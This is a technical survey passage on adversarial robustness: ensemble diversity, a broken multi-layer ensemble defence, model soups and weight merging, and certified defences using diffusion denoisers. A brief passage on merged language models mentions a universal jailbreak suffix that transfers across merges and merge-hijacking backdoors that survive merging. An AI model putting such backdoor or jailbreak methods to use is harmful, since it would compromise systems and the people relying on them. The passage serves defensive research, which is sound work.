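If shared weaknesses limit ensembles, one remedy is to train the members so that the same alteration is less likely to fool them all. ADP encourages members to give different probabilities to the classes they do not rank first. DVERGE uses adversarial training to make members rely on different fragile features. TRS makes each member's output change smoothly with the input and pushes the members' gradients in different directions because, according to its theory, both properties are necessary for low transfer of attacks between members.

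All three methods need training that involves the whole ensemble, so they can't combine models that other people have already published. They do reduce the transfer of attacks between models. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three ResNet-20 networks trained with DVERGE and found that each one kept about 87% accuracy on attacks made against the others but failed completely on attacks aimed directly at it.

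Random choice among these three networks kept 43.4% accuracy under the usual attack, but only 14.9% under ARC. If no alteration could fool more than one network, the ensemble would have kept about two thirds of its accuracy. For most pictures, there must therefore have been single alterations that fooled two or all three networks, even though attacks made on one network rarely found them. Low transfer shows only that an attack on one model seldom fools another by accident.

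ARC also did better than the usual attack against ensembles trained with ADP and TRS, by a large margin for TRS. Neither method was designed for random choice, so the figures don't show how robust their averages are. For ADP, separate evidence comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who broke the original defence with an adaptive attack.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

An ensemble can also combine predictions from several layers of one network, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) did in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They had found that when an attack changed the final output from dog to car, the earlier layers still mostly represented a dog.

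The network also receives each picture at several resolutions. For CIFAR-10, the method makes versions 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across and enlarges the smaller ones to the original size. It adds noise, small shifts and slight colour changes, and stacks the four versions into one input. A linear classifier then makes a prediction from each chosen layer.

CrossMax combines the predictions of several predictors. It first subtracts each predictor's highest logit from all its logits, so that its top class scores 0. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest of the predictors' adjusted scores from all their scores for that class. Finally, it takes each class's median score across the predictors, or a fixed rank such as the third highest, and picks the class with the highest result.

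Suppose three predictors give logits for cat and dog of (3, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 12). A plain average picks dog because of the third predictor's 12. CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's largest logit, which gives (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−12, 0). It then subtracts each class's largest value across predictors, which changes nothing here because both are 0. The medians are 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so CrossMax picks cat despite the third predictor's extreme logit.

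Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, with no adversarial training. The method still involved retraining, since they took a ResNet-152 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on the stacked, noisy pictures.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the model with the published code and found that it masks gradients. The random changes to the input make the loss jump as the image changes, and CrossMax hides the gradient further. They therefore attacked a copy of the model that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then tested the resulting images on the real model. They also averaged the gradient over many random versions of each input. The table shows how accuracy fell as they improved the attack.

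| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

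Robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The test used only 100 images per dataset, so the final figures could be off by several points, but the drops are much too large to be due to chance. A little robustness seems to remain, since a standard classifier would score about zero.

One argument for the defence was that attacks on it produced changes people could recognise, such as cat-like features in a picture altered so that the model would classify it as a cat. Robust models often show this behaviour, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that it doesn't prove robustness. Fort found a bug in an earlier version of their attack that allowed changes up to ten times the permitted size.

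The result also casts doubt on an earlier experiment in the original paper, which combined ten standard ResNet-18 networks. With a budget of 6/255 on CIFAR-10, CrossMax gave 17 times the robust accuracy of ordinary averaging. That test used only two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, which can make CrossMax look more robust than it is. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100 after adding light adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues could not test those versions because neither the models nor their training code was public.

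## Averaging the weights of models

Averaging outputs or taking a vote means running every network on every picture. Averaging the networks' weights instead produces a single network of the original size, so classifying a picture takes no extra computation:

θ = w · θ₁ + (1 − w) · θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the complete lists of weights of two networks, and w is the share taken from the first. If a weight is 0.4 in the first network and 0.8 in the second, w = 0.25 gives 0.7. Researchers call the result a model soup, after *Model soups* (2022), which found that averaging several fine-tuned versions of a pre-trained network often gave a better classifier than picking the best version.

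A soup is also easier to test than MixedNUTS. It has no voting step or other added component, so gradient attacks can target it directly.

### Why unrelated networks do not average

The formula pairs weights by position, so both networks need the same architecture. The ResNet and WideResNet in the CIFAR-100 mix therefore can't be combined by averaging their weights, although mixing their outputs works.

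Even with the same architecture, two networks may do the same calculation in different places. A tiny network might have two units, for example. Each unit multiplies the input by its input weight and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The network then multiplies each unit's output by that unit's output weight and adds the products.

| Network | Input weights | Output weights |
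|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| B | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Networks A and B both return any number unchanged. For an input of 3, A's units give 3 and 0, B's give 0 and 3, and both networks output 3. The networks differ only in the order of their units, but averaging their weights produces a network that outputs 0 for every input.

Networks trained from different random weights usually end up with their units in different orders, so methods such as Git Re-Basin, which *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) cites, reorder one network's units to match the other's before merging. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) matched pairs of transformers, with mixed results. For a pair whose loss stayed low along the straight line between the two sets of weights, the matched model was more accurate than the original on noisy images, scoring 22.46% instead of 17.97% under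 the heaviest Gaussian noise. For a pair without such a line, matching the full model severely lowered accuracy even on clean images.

A simpler approach is to start both networks from the same pre-trained weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so corresponding units stay in the same positions in both networks. Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) write in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint often lie in a shared "low-loss basin", a region of weights where the loss stays low.

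### Averaging a standard and a robust network

In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) tried to average the weights of a standard and a robust vision transformer that they had trained separately on ImageNet. They also tried this with a standard and a robust model that shared almost all their weights. The table shows results for both, with robust accuracy measured by a 40-step PGD attack at 4/255.

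| Share of standard weights | Trained separately, clean | Trained separately, robust | Shared weights, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.88% | 56.19% | 78.25% |
| 0.1 | 28.72% | 8.56% | 78.63% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 0.01% | 81.49% |
| 0.9 | 78.56% | 0.01% | 83.69% |
| 1 | 82.64% | 0.00% | 83.76% |

Averaging the weights of the two separate networks equally gives about the clean accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Taking only 10% of the weights from the standard network removes most of the robustness. In the same study, averaging the outputs of a separately trained standard and robust network gave 82.86% clean accuracy, so the networks themselves did not cause the failure.

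The shared version uses adapters, which are small sets of weights used for only one kind of input, while the rest of the network is used for all kinds. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and adds one extra learned token. Rebuffi and colleagues trained two versions of this extra token, one for clean pictures and one for attacked pictures. Each has 768 numbers, and both share the rest of the network's 86 million weights.

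With the clean token, the network reached 83.76% accuracy on clean images. With the robust token, it reached 52.19% accuracy under PGD, four points lower than the network trained only on adversarial images. A network trained on both clean and adversarial images without separate tokens had no robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues could not explain why so few extra weights make such a difference.

Choosing between the two tokens requires knowing whether a picture has been attacked. Averaging the tokens removes that requirement, and changing each token's share of the average trades clean accuracy smoothly for robustness. Averaging the probabilities from the two tokens gives a somewhat better trade-off, with 83.24% clean accuracy at the halfway point compared with 81.49% for averaging the tokens themselves, but it needs two passes through the network.

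This success is little evidence of whether finished models can be combined, because the average involves less than 0.001% of the weights, and Rebuffi and colleagues had to train everything together from scratch for 300 epochs.

### Soups made from one robust network

In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) averaged complete networks to try to make a model resistant to attacks under three norms, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1. A network trained against one norm usually remains vulnerable to the others. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes to an image. Their ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10 was 12, enough to move 12 of the 3,072 pixel values from one extreme to the other.

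Their CIFAR-10 recipe has three steps:

1. Train a WideResNet adversarially against one norm for 200 epochs.
2. Fine-tune a copy against each of the other norms for 10 epochs.
3. Average the original and the copies, and adjust the shares to get the desired balance.

On ImageNet, they trained a vision transformer against ℓ∞ attacks for 300 epochs and fine-tuned copies of it for a third of an epoch to three epochs.

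Shifting the shares from one network to another gradually traded one kind of robustness for the other. Some soups beat the specialists. On CIFAR-10, a soup of 90% ℓ∞ network and 10% its ℓ2 copy resisted ℓ∞ attacks better than the ℓ∞ network alone. On ImageNet, the best share of the ℓ∞ network was above 1, which means subtracting some of the ℓ2 copy.

Resisting all three norms at once was harder. The best soup classified 42.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under every attack, compared with 47.2% for MAX, which attacks each training picture under all three norms and trains on the most damaging result. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned a robust network with MAX for the same 10 epochs. MAX needed about three times as many attacks per epoch, but only one fine-tuned network. Someone who knows in advance which attacks matter, and how much, would do better with MAX. The soup is more useful when the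 balance between attacks may change later, because adjusting it needs no training.

### Natural changes in the pictures

Croce and colleagues also tested soups on ImageNet and seven variants of it, including drawings, sketches and pictures with blur or noise. The soups combined four transformers: the ℓ∞ network, its ℓ2 and ℓ1 copies, and a copy fine-tuned on clean pictures for 100 epochs.

To choose the shares, they tried 460 combinations on up to 1,280 labelled pictures from each dataset. About 100 pictures would have been enough to find a good soup. In one variant, called conflict stimuli, each picture has the shape of one object and the texture of another. Results on it differ so much between models that the table also gives an average without it.

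| Model | Passes per picture | Average of all eight | Average without conflict stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 | 55.8% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 1 | 56.1% | 55.6% |
| Averaged outputs of the four networks | 4 | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| AdvProp | 1 | 60.1% | 63.2% |
| One soup for all datasets | 1 | 59.5% | 62.4% |
| A separate soup for each dataset | 1 | 64.2% | 63.8% |

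AdvProp trains one network on clean and attacked pictures, with separate normalisation layers for each. Separate soups beat it by four points overall, but by less than one point when the conflict stimuli are excluded. On the conflict stimuli, the best soup scored 67.03%, the ℓ∞ network 59.45% and the standard network 30.47%. The best soups for this dataset gave the clean-trained copy a share of −0.4. Croce and colleagues suspect that subtracting it reduces the network's reliance on texture.

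The separate soups also had an advantage over AdvProp because their shares were chosen using labelled pictures from each dataset. The single soup is a fairer comparison, and it scored slightly below AdvProp on both averages.

### Robustness as a patch

If robustness corresponds to a particular change in the weights, one might store that change and add it to other networks. Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Robust Weight Signatures*, tried this for 19 kinds of image corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, but did not test adversarial attacks.

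They started from one pre-trained network and trained two versions, one on clean pictures and one on pictures with a single kind of corruption. For each version, they computed how far its weights had moved from the start. They then removed the part of the second movement that pointed in the same direction as the first. If the clean version moved by (2, 0) and the corrupted one by (3, 1), the shared part is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 1). This remainder is the robust weight signature:

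patched weights = standard weights + α · signature

Here α sets the strength of the patch. Most of the change was in the early layers, so Cai and colleagues kept only the changes to the first five. The table shows average accuracy on corrupted pictures for a VGG-16, an older type of image network.

| Dataset | Standard network | With the matching patch | Network trained for that corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
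| CIFAR-10 | 65.44% | 84.86% | 88.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.76% | 58.78% | 64.72% |
| TinyImageNet | 23.58% | 44.66% | 51.55% |

The standard network and all 19 patches together took 1.7 times the storage space of one network, compared with 20 times for 20 full networks. The patches also worked on other datasets. Compressed patches made on CIFAR-10 raised a CIFAR-100 network's accuracy on corrupted pictures from 36.76% to 55.65%. On full ImageNet, patches from TinyImageNet raised accuracy on corrupted pictures from 11.14% to 17.53%, while ordinary training on such pictures with the same amount of computation reached 14.52%.

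These results assume that the user always knows which corruption is present and applies the right patch. A camera system might detect fog with a weather sensor, but attackers do not disclose their attacks. The method also depends on starting both versions from the same pre-trained network. When Cai and colleagues started both from the same random weights instead, they could not extract useful signatures.

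The work discussed here does not test whether a similar patch would transfer adversarial robustness. Croce and colleagues' soups suggest that it might between networks fine-tuned from the same robust network, but Rebuffi and colleagues' failed attempt at averaging is a reason to doubt that it would between unrelated networks.

### Merged models under attack

Even when robust networks start from the same weights, training can move those weights too far apart to average. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, describe this problem for CLIP encoders fine-tuned with different losses. Their method, CARE, trains one encoder with TeCoA's loss and another with FARE's, and adds a term that pulls their outputs on clean pictures together. After every training step, it moves a third encoder's weights 0.1% of the way towards the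 average of the first two encoders' weights.

The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 for encoders also trained at 4/255.

| Encoder | ImageNet | Average of 13 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, trained alone | 44.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained alone | 33.3% | 32.4% |
| TeCoA member of CARE | 49.4% | 28.4% |
| FARE member of CARE | 37.6% | 33.3% |
| CARE's averaged encoder | 47.1% | 34.5% |

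The averaged encoder beats both separately trained encoders in each column. But on ImageNet, the jointly trained TeCoA member did better than the averaged encoder, so the gain there came from joint training. Averaging helped mainly by producing one encoder that does well in both columns. With a smaller CLIP model, CARE's overall robust accuracy was no better than TeCoA's.

In *Mixup Model Merge*, Zhou, Chang and Wu (2025) merged pairs of language models fine-tuned from Llama-2-13B for mathematics, programming or following instructions. They chose the merging ratio at random and compared the result with a conventional merge. They then altered the prompts by misspelling words, replacing words with similar ones or adding irrelevant sentences, and measured the relative drop in performance at judging sentiment and judging grammar.

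Across three pairs of models, the random ratio reduced the drop in 11 of 18 comparisons. It helped in five of six cases with added sentences but only two of six with misspellings. Some comparisons mean little; for example, one conventional merge scored 10.55% on the sentiment task before any attack, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Zhou and colleagues did not attack the unmerged models, so their results show that the ratio matters but can't show whether merging itself makes a model more or less robust.

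Merging relies on models sharing a starting point, which also helps attackers because they can often download the same base model. The survey *Deep Model Merging* (2024) warns that attacks developed on open weights may work on models fine-tuned from them. Zhe and colleagues found that merging language models can still expose weaknesses of their common base even when each model had its own safety training, and that one attack can work on many merges.

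Merging also requires trust in whoever supplied the models. In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), one malicious model introduced hidden behaviour that survived merging and worked more than 90% of the time. The merged model still performed normally on its usual tasks, so ordinary accuracy tests are a poor way to detect such attacks. *RogueMerge* (2026) reports similar attacks that do not depend on which other models go into the merge.

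### When averaging needs no training

Weight averaging requires no training when suitable models fine-tuned from the same weights already exist. Such models are common for language, and Zhou and colleagues used three that others had published. They are probably rare among robust image classifiers, since different groups train these with different architectures and starting weights.

Someone with a single robust network can make the other networks to average with fairly little computation. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, 5% of the original 200, and for one epoch on ImageNet, 0.3% of the original 300. However, an ImageNet epoch against ℓ1 attacks takes roughly six times as much computation because it uses 20 attack steps instead of two. Finding a path between robust networks can take further training. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024)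 retrained a copy for 10 epochs and then trained the path between the two networks.

Croce and colleagues note that short fine-tuning does not work well from a standard network, so someone who has only a standard network still needs full adversarial training to get the first robust one. If an unrelated robust network is available, its outputs can be mixed with those of another network, but its weights cannot be averaged into a soup.

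## Placing a pre-trained denoiser before a pre-trained classifier

Most of the combinations so far get their robustness from at least one adversarially trained network. If a denoiser cleans each picture before a classifier labels it, neither model needs robust training. When the defender also adds random noise before denoising and repeats the process many times, the result comes with a proof of robustness. Systems that clean each picture only once have no such proof, and their measured robustness has fallen sharply under better attacks.

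### Randomised smoothing and its radius

The proof comes from randomised smoothing, the vote over many noisy copies of a picture described earlier. The noise shifts every pixel value by an independent amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Cohen and colleagues proved that an attacker cannot change the most common answer with any alteration whose ℓ2 norm is below:

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

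Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and p_B is the probability that it gets the second most common. Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in the certificate for mixed classifiers. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.4 instead, R falls to 0.13.

The proof is easiest to picture with two classes. Changing the image shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. In the worst case, the classifier's wrong answers all lie beyond a flat boundary, and the shift moves the copies straight towards it. If the classifier labels 90% of the copies correctly before the shift, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from their centre, or 0.64 when σ is 0.5. The right class keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary. The formula is tight because this worst-case classifier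 fails just beyond the radius.

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, which can be a network of any size or several models in a row. But nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how often that class appears.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. Assume the worst about the rest by setting p_B to 1 − p_A.
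4. If the bound on p_A is above one half, report the class and its radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The number of copies limits the radius even when every copy gets the same answer. The table applies their formula for this best case.

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | With σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 × σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 × σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 × σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 × σ | 0.95 |

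Adding more noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so σ trades clean accuracy for robustness.

### Why an ordinary classifier needs a denoiser

The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 typically has an ℓ2 norm of about 97, almost 200 times a certified radius of 0.5. An ordinary classifier, trained without such noise, often gets these noisy pictures wrong, which leaves p_A too low for a useful certificate. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training their classifiers on noisy pictures.

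*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier. Each noisy copy passes through the denoiser and then the classifier, and the vote works as before. The paper reports certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the system classifies correctly with a radius of at least a stated size. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

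| System | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 12% | 4% |
| Ordinary classifier with denoiser | 60% | 33% |
| Classifier trained on noisy pictures | 70% | 52% |

The denoiser only has to remove the random noise that the defender added, not find or undo the attacker's change, which would be much harder. An attacker can target the denoiser as well as the classifier, but the certificate covers the two together.

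This version still required training a new denoiser for each noise level. Salman and colleagues first trained each one to reproduce the clean picture, then fine-tuned it so that the classifier gave the denoised picture the same label as the clean one. The fine-tuning left artefacts in the denoised pictures but raised certified accuracy.

Fine-tuning the denoiser normally uses the classifier's gradients, but another classifier's gradients can replace them. This substitution lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by only two percentage points, to 31%. Salman and colleagues could therefore protect commercial image-recognition services run by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai without access to their models. They sent each service 100 noisy copies of each of 100 pictures, and the denoiser improved certified accuracy on all four services.

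### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Diffusion models, which earlier supplied synthetic images for adversarial training, are already trained to remove random noise. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) places a published diffusion model before a published classifier without any further training.

The only adjustment is to match the two kinds of noise. At step t of its training process, a diffusion model sees a picture of the form:

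√a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · noise

Here x is the clean picture, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. Randomised smoothing adds noise without shrinking the picture. Dividing the expression by √a_t leaves x plus noise with a standard deviation of √((1 − a_t)/a_t), so the right step is the one where:

σ² = (1 − a_t) / a_t

These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, twice the range in which researchers state certified radii, so noise of 0.25 becomes 0.5. The equation then gives a_t = 0.8. Each noisy copy goes through the following steps:

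1. Add noise with σ = 0.5 to the rescaled picture.
2. Multiply the result by √0.8, or about 0.89.
3. Run the diffusion model once, at the step where a_t = 0.8, to estimate the clean picture.
4. Classify the estimate.

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy. They ran 10,000 noisy copies of each of 1,000 test pictures through both models. The next table compares the certified accuracy at each radius with the best result from the specially trained systems they list.

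| ℓ2 radius | Salman and colleagues | Best specially trained system | Carlini and colleagues | Their clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 57.0% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| 1.0 | 14% | 44.6% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 39.8% | 38.1% | 77.1% |
| 2.0 | – | 30.4% | 29.5% | 60.0% |
| 3.0 | – | 23.4% | 13.1% | 60.0% |

In Carlini and colleagues' results, their system beats trained ones up to a radius of 1.0, not up to 2 as they say. At 1.5 and 2.0, a trained ensemble called DRT is slightly ahead, though with 1,000 pictures, differences of one or two points could be chance. At 3.0, DRT leads by ten points. Carlini and colleagues suspect that diffusion models invent content when a picture is extremely noisy, which can turn it into a picture of a different class.

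No single system achieves all the results in their column, because they chose the best noise level for each radius. With σ = 0.25, the system certifies 71.1% at radius 0.5 but nothing at 1.0, because it cannot certify a radius above 0.80 with 10,000 copies. With σ = 0.5, it certifies 67.8% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0.

The comparison also favours the combined system because its classifier had learned from more data than the systems trained for robustness. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, a classifier pre-trained on a larger dataset reached 63.0%, while one trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7%. The best earlier system reached 63.4%. A little fine-tuning on denoised images made up for the missing data, raising the weaker classifier to 63.8%.

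Carlini and colleagues ran the diffusion model only once per noisy copy, although it normally removes noise over many steps and adds some fresh noise after each. The many-step version produced sharper pictures, but they sometimes showed a different object. A sampler that adds no fresh noise avoided this problem. For one CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 1.0, it raised accuracy on noisy pictures from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 passes through the diffusion model instead of one.

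### Certified results since 2025

More recent systems keep this design and improve its parts. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, a 2025 paper, argues that diffusion models misjudge the noise in a picture, so the denoised pictures differ from those the classifier learned from. The paper set new records for certified ℓ2 accuracy on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST by training the classifier to withstand these errors, so its method is no longer training-free.

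Other work changes how the noise is added or removed. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) steers a many-step denoising process to suit each picture while keeping a guarantee. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, the routing method mentioned earlier, also uses a diffusion model as its denoiser.

### Purification without a certificate

Running thousands of copies is too slow for many uses. Adversarial purification cleans the picture and classifies it once, without a vote or a proof of robustness. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues built from a published diffusion model in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It adds a moderate amount of noise to the picture, removes the noise over many small steps and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. There must be enough noise to remove the attack without destroying the object. On CIFAR-10, Nie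 and colleagues added noise up to a tenth of the way through the diffusion process.

DiffPure's results looked better than those of adversarial training. With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of that architecture in the paper's comparison had 65.24% robust accuracy without extra data. DiffPure also seemed to resist several kinds of attack without training on any of them.

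In one of their own tests, they removed the noise without any randomness, and robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. Much of the apparent robustness therefore depended on the random noise, which also makes attacks harder to test.

### How better attacks lowered the scores

A white-box attack needs the gradient through every denoising step, and storing all the steps takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used a method that reconstructs the gradient with little memory but depends on an accurate numerical solver. Others avoided the problem by computing the gradient as if the purifier left the picture unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this works for simple filters but not for diffusion purifiers, which noticeably change even clean pictures.

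In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed gradients directly. Where memory ran out, they attacked a version with fewer denoising steps and tested the altered pictures on the full defence. They also replaced AutoAttack with a 200-step PGD attack that averages each gradient over 20 random purifications. The table compares their results with scores from earlier kinds of attack. GDMP is another diffusion purifier, and DISCO is a different type of denoiser.

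| Defence | Earlier attack | Lee and Kim's attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 70.64% | 46.84% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 71.29% | 51.13% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 40.93% | 38.71% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO, CIFAR-10 | 47.18% | 0.00% |

The ImageNet score barely changed, but that attack took only 20 steps, so the true figure may be lower. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure fell well below adversarial training, which reached 66.01% with the smaller architecture under PGD. *ADBM* (2024) then used another attack to lower DiffPure's score from 51.13% to 45.83%.

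Lee and Kim also tried to improve purification by repeating it eight times with gradually increasing noise and combining ten runs. This raised robust accuracy to 55.82% on CIFAR-10, still ten points below adversarial training. On ImageNet it reached 42.15%, three points above the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 they tested.

Adding a purifier to a robust classifier lowered its robust accuracy. One adversarially trained network dropped from 69.03% to 58.24%. Nie and colleagues had found that the combination helped, but they had used the weaker test.

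### Randomness and repeated attempts

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker the exact random numbers the defence would use, and purification lost most of its robustness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) gives the remaining accuracy as 16.8%. An attacker would rarely know the random numbers, so this figure mainly shows how little purification achieves without the randomness.

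Liu and Wei also found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 pictures further from the originals, raising the average ℓ2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. But when they fixed the random numbers, pictures that started within about 1.00 of their common centre ended within 0.24. Purification therefore shrinks the differences an attacker can make, which explains why some robustness remains.

Attackers don't need to know the random numbers if they can submit the same picture repeatedly. Repeated submission also weakens defenses that choose among models at random. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that testing each attacked picture only once underestimates this risk.

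In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) corrected errors in earlier gradient code and counted repeated attempts, and robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. They argue that because the purifier is itself a neural network, an attacker can steer it into producing an image that the classifier gets wrong. Taking a majority vote over several purifications restored some robustness, but smooth changes spread across neighbouring pixels reduced it to about zero.

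Such tests take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a weakened purifier with only nine diffusion steps, which took two days on two A100 graphics processors. The attack started with 64 correctly classified pictures and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. Many published scores come from small samples for the same reason. *NADD* (2026), a purification method, follows Lee and Kim's protocol but measures robust accuracy on 512 pictures.

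### What the certificate covers and costs

Denoised smoothing avoids this sequence of broken estimates because a better attack cannot lower a certified score. But its certificates cover only small ℓ2 changes. Even with σ = 1.0 and 10,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 3.2, while shifting every value by ImageNet's usual 4/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1. Kassis and colleagues add that a change can exceed the certified radius and still be too subtle for people to notice.

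Certification is also slow. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 copies a second on an A100, so certifying one picture with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes. For ImageNet, they report 1.5 seconds per image. At that rate, 10,000 copies would take more than four hours, or about eight minutes if the 1.5 seconds is for a batch of 32.

The system needs far fewer copies to give an answer without measuring its radius. With Cohen and colleagues' specially trained ImageNet classifier, 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and gave 65% clean accuracy. The system abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can make it abstain more often by bringing the top two classes close to a tie, even with a change smaller than the certified radius.

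## Vision-language and language models

The combinations described so far protect classifiers that pick from a fixed list of classes. Many current systems write text instead, often about a picture. LLaVA, for instance, uses CLIP's image encoder, which an attacker can fool with tiny changes to a picture. To defend such systems, a developer might add a robust encoder beside CLIP, correct each picture as CLIP processes it, or combine the outputs of several language models.

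### Adding a robust image encoder

In June 2026, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* tested LLaVA with one or two image encoders. The encoders included the original CLIP, the adversarially fine-tuned FARE, and two adversarially trained AdvXL models, H and G. The researchers retrained LLaVA for each combination, so the method requires training. They attacked the images with full knowledge of the whole system.

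The table gives caption scores on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and average accuracy on three sets of questions about pictures. Caption scores can exceed 100.

| Image encoders | Captions, no attack | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, no attack | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 12.4 | 57.8% | 18.5% |
| FARE | 117.9 | 61.1 | 54.7% | 32.2% |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 93.2 | 53.6% | 41.3% |
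| AdvXL-G with CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 | 57.8% | 17.9% |
| AdvXL-G with FARE | 116.8 | 64.8 | 53.9% | 32.1% |
| AdvXL-G with AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 94.4 | 53.2% | 41.7% |

Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G raised caption quality on unaltered images almost to CLIP's level but removed most of the robustness. Adding FARE lowered scores under attack to about FARE's level. Combining two robust encoders worked about as well as using either one alone. The study concludes that the least robust encoder limits the robustness of the whole system. This limit is approximate, since under attack AdvXL-G with CLIP did slightly better than CLIP alone at captioning and slightly worse at answering questions.

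Adding CLIP as a second encoder did help when there was no attack. On a test of whether the model reports objects that are not in the picture, AdvXL-G scored 82.4 out of 100 by itself and 86.3 with CLIP, about the same as CLIP alone.

A mixed classifier avoids this collapse because probabilities limit how much a fooled classifier can add to a wrong class. Each encoder's features are numbers with no such limit, which the language model multiplies by learned weights and adds together. Suppose one unit adds a number from each encoder, and a positive total means "dog". The robust encoder gives 2 with or without an attack. If CLIP gives 3 for the clean picture and −10 for the attacked one, the total drops from 5 to −8, because the robust encoder's 2 is too small to keep it positive.

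Training on ordinary pictures probably makes this worse, because it rewards the language model for relying on whichever encoder describes those pictures best. The combined system's caption score on clean pictures was almost the same as CLIP's, which suggests the language model relied mainly on CLIP.

The two encoders did not share weaknesses. Images altered by up to 4/255 to fool the CLIP system cut its caption score to 3.0 but left the AdvXL-G system at 110.3, almost its normal score. When attacks on one model rarely fool another, voting among the models or choosing one at random can help, but here it didn't matter because fooling CLIP was enough.

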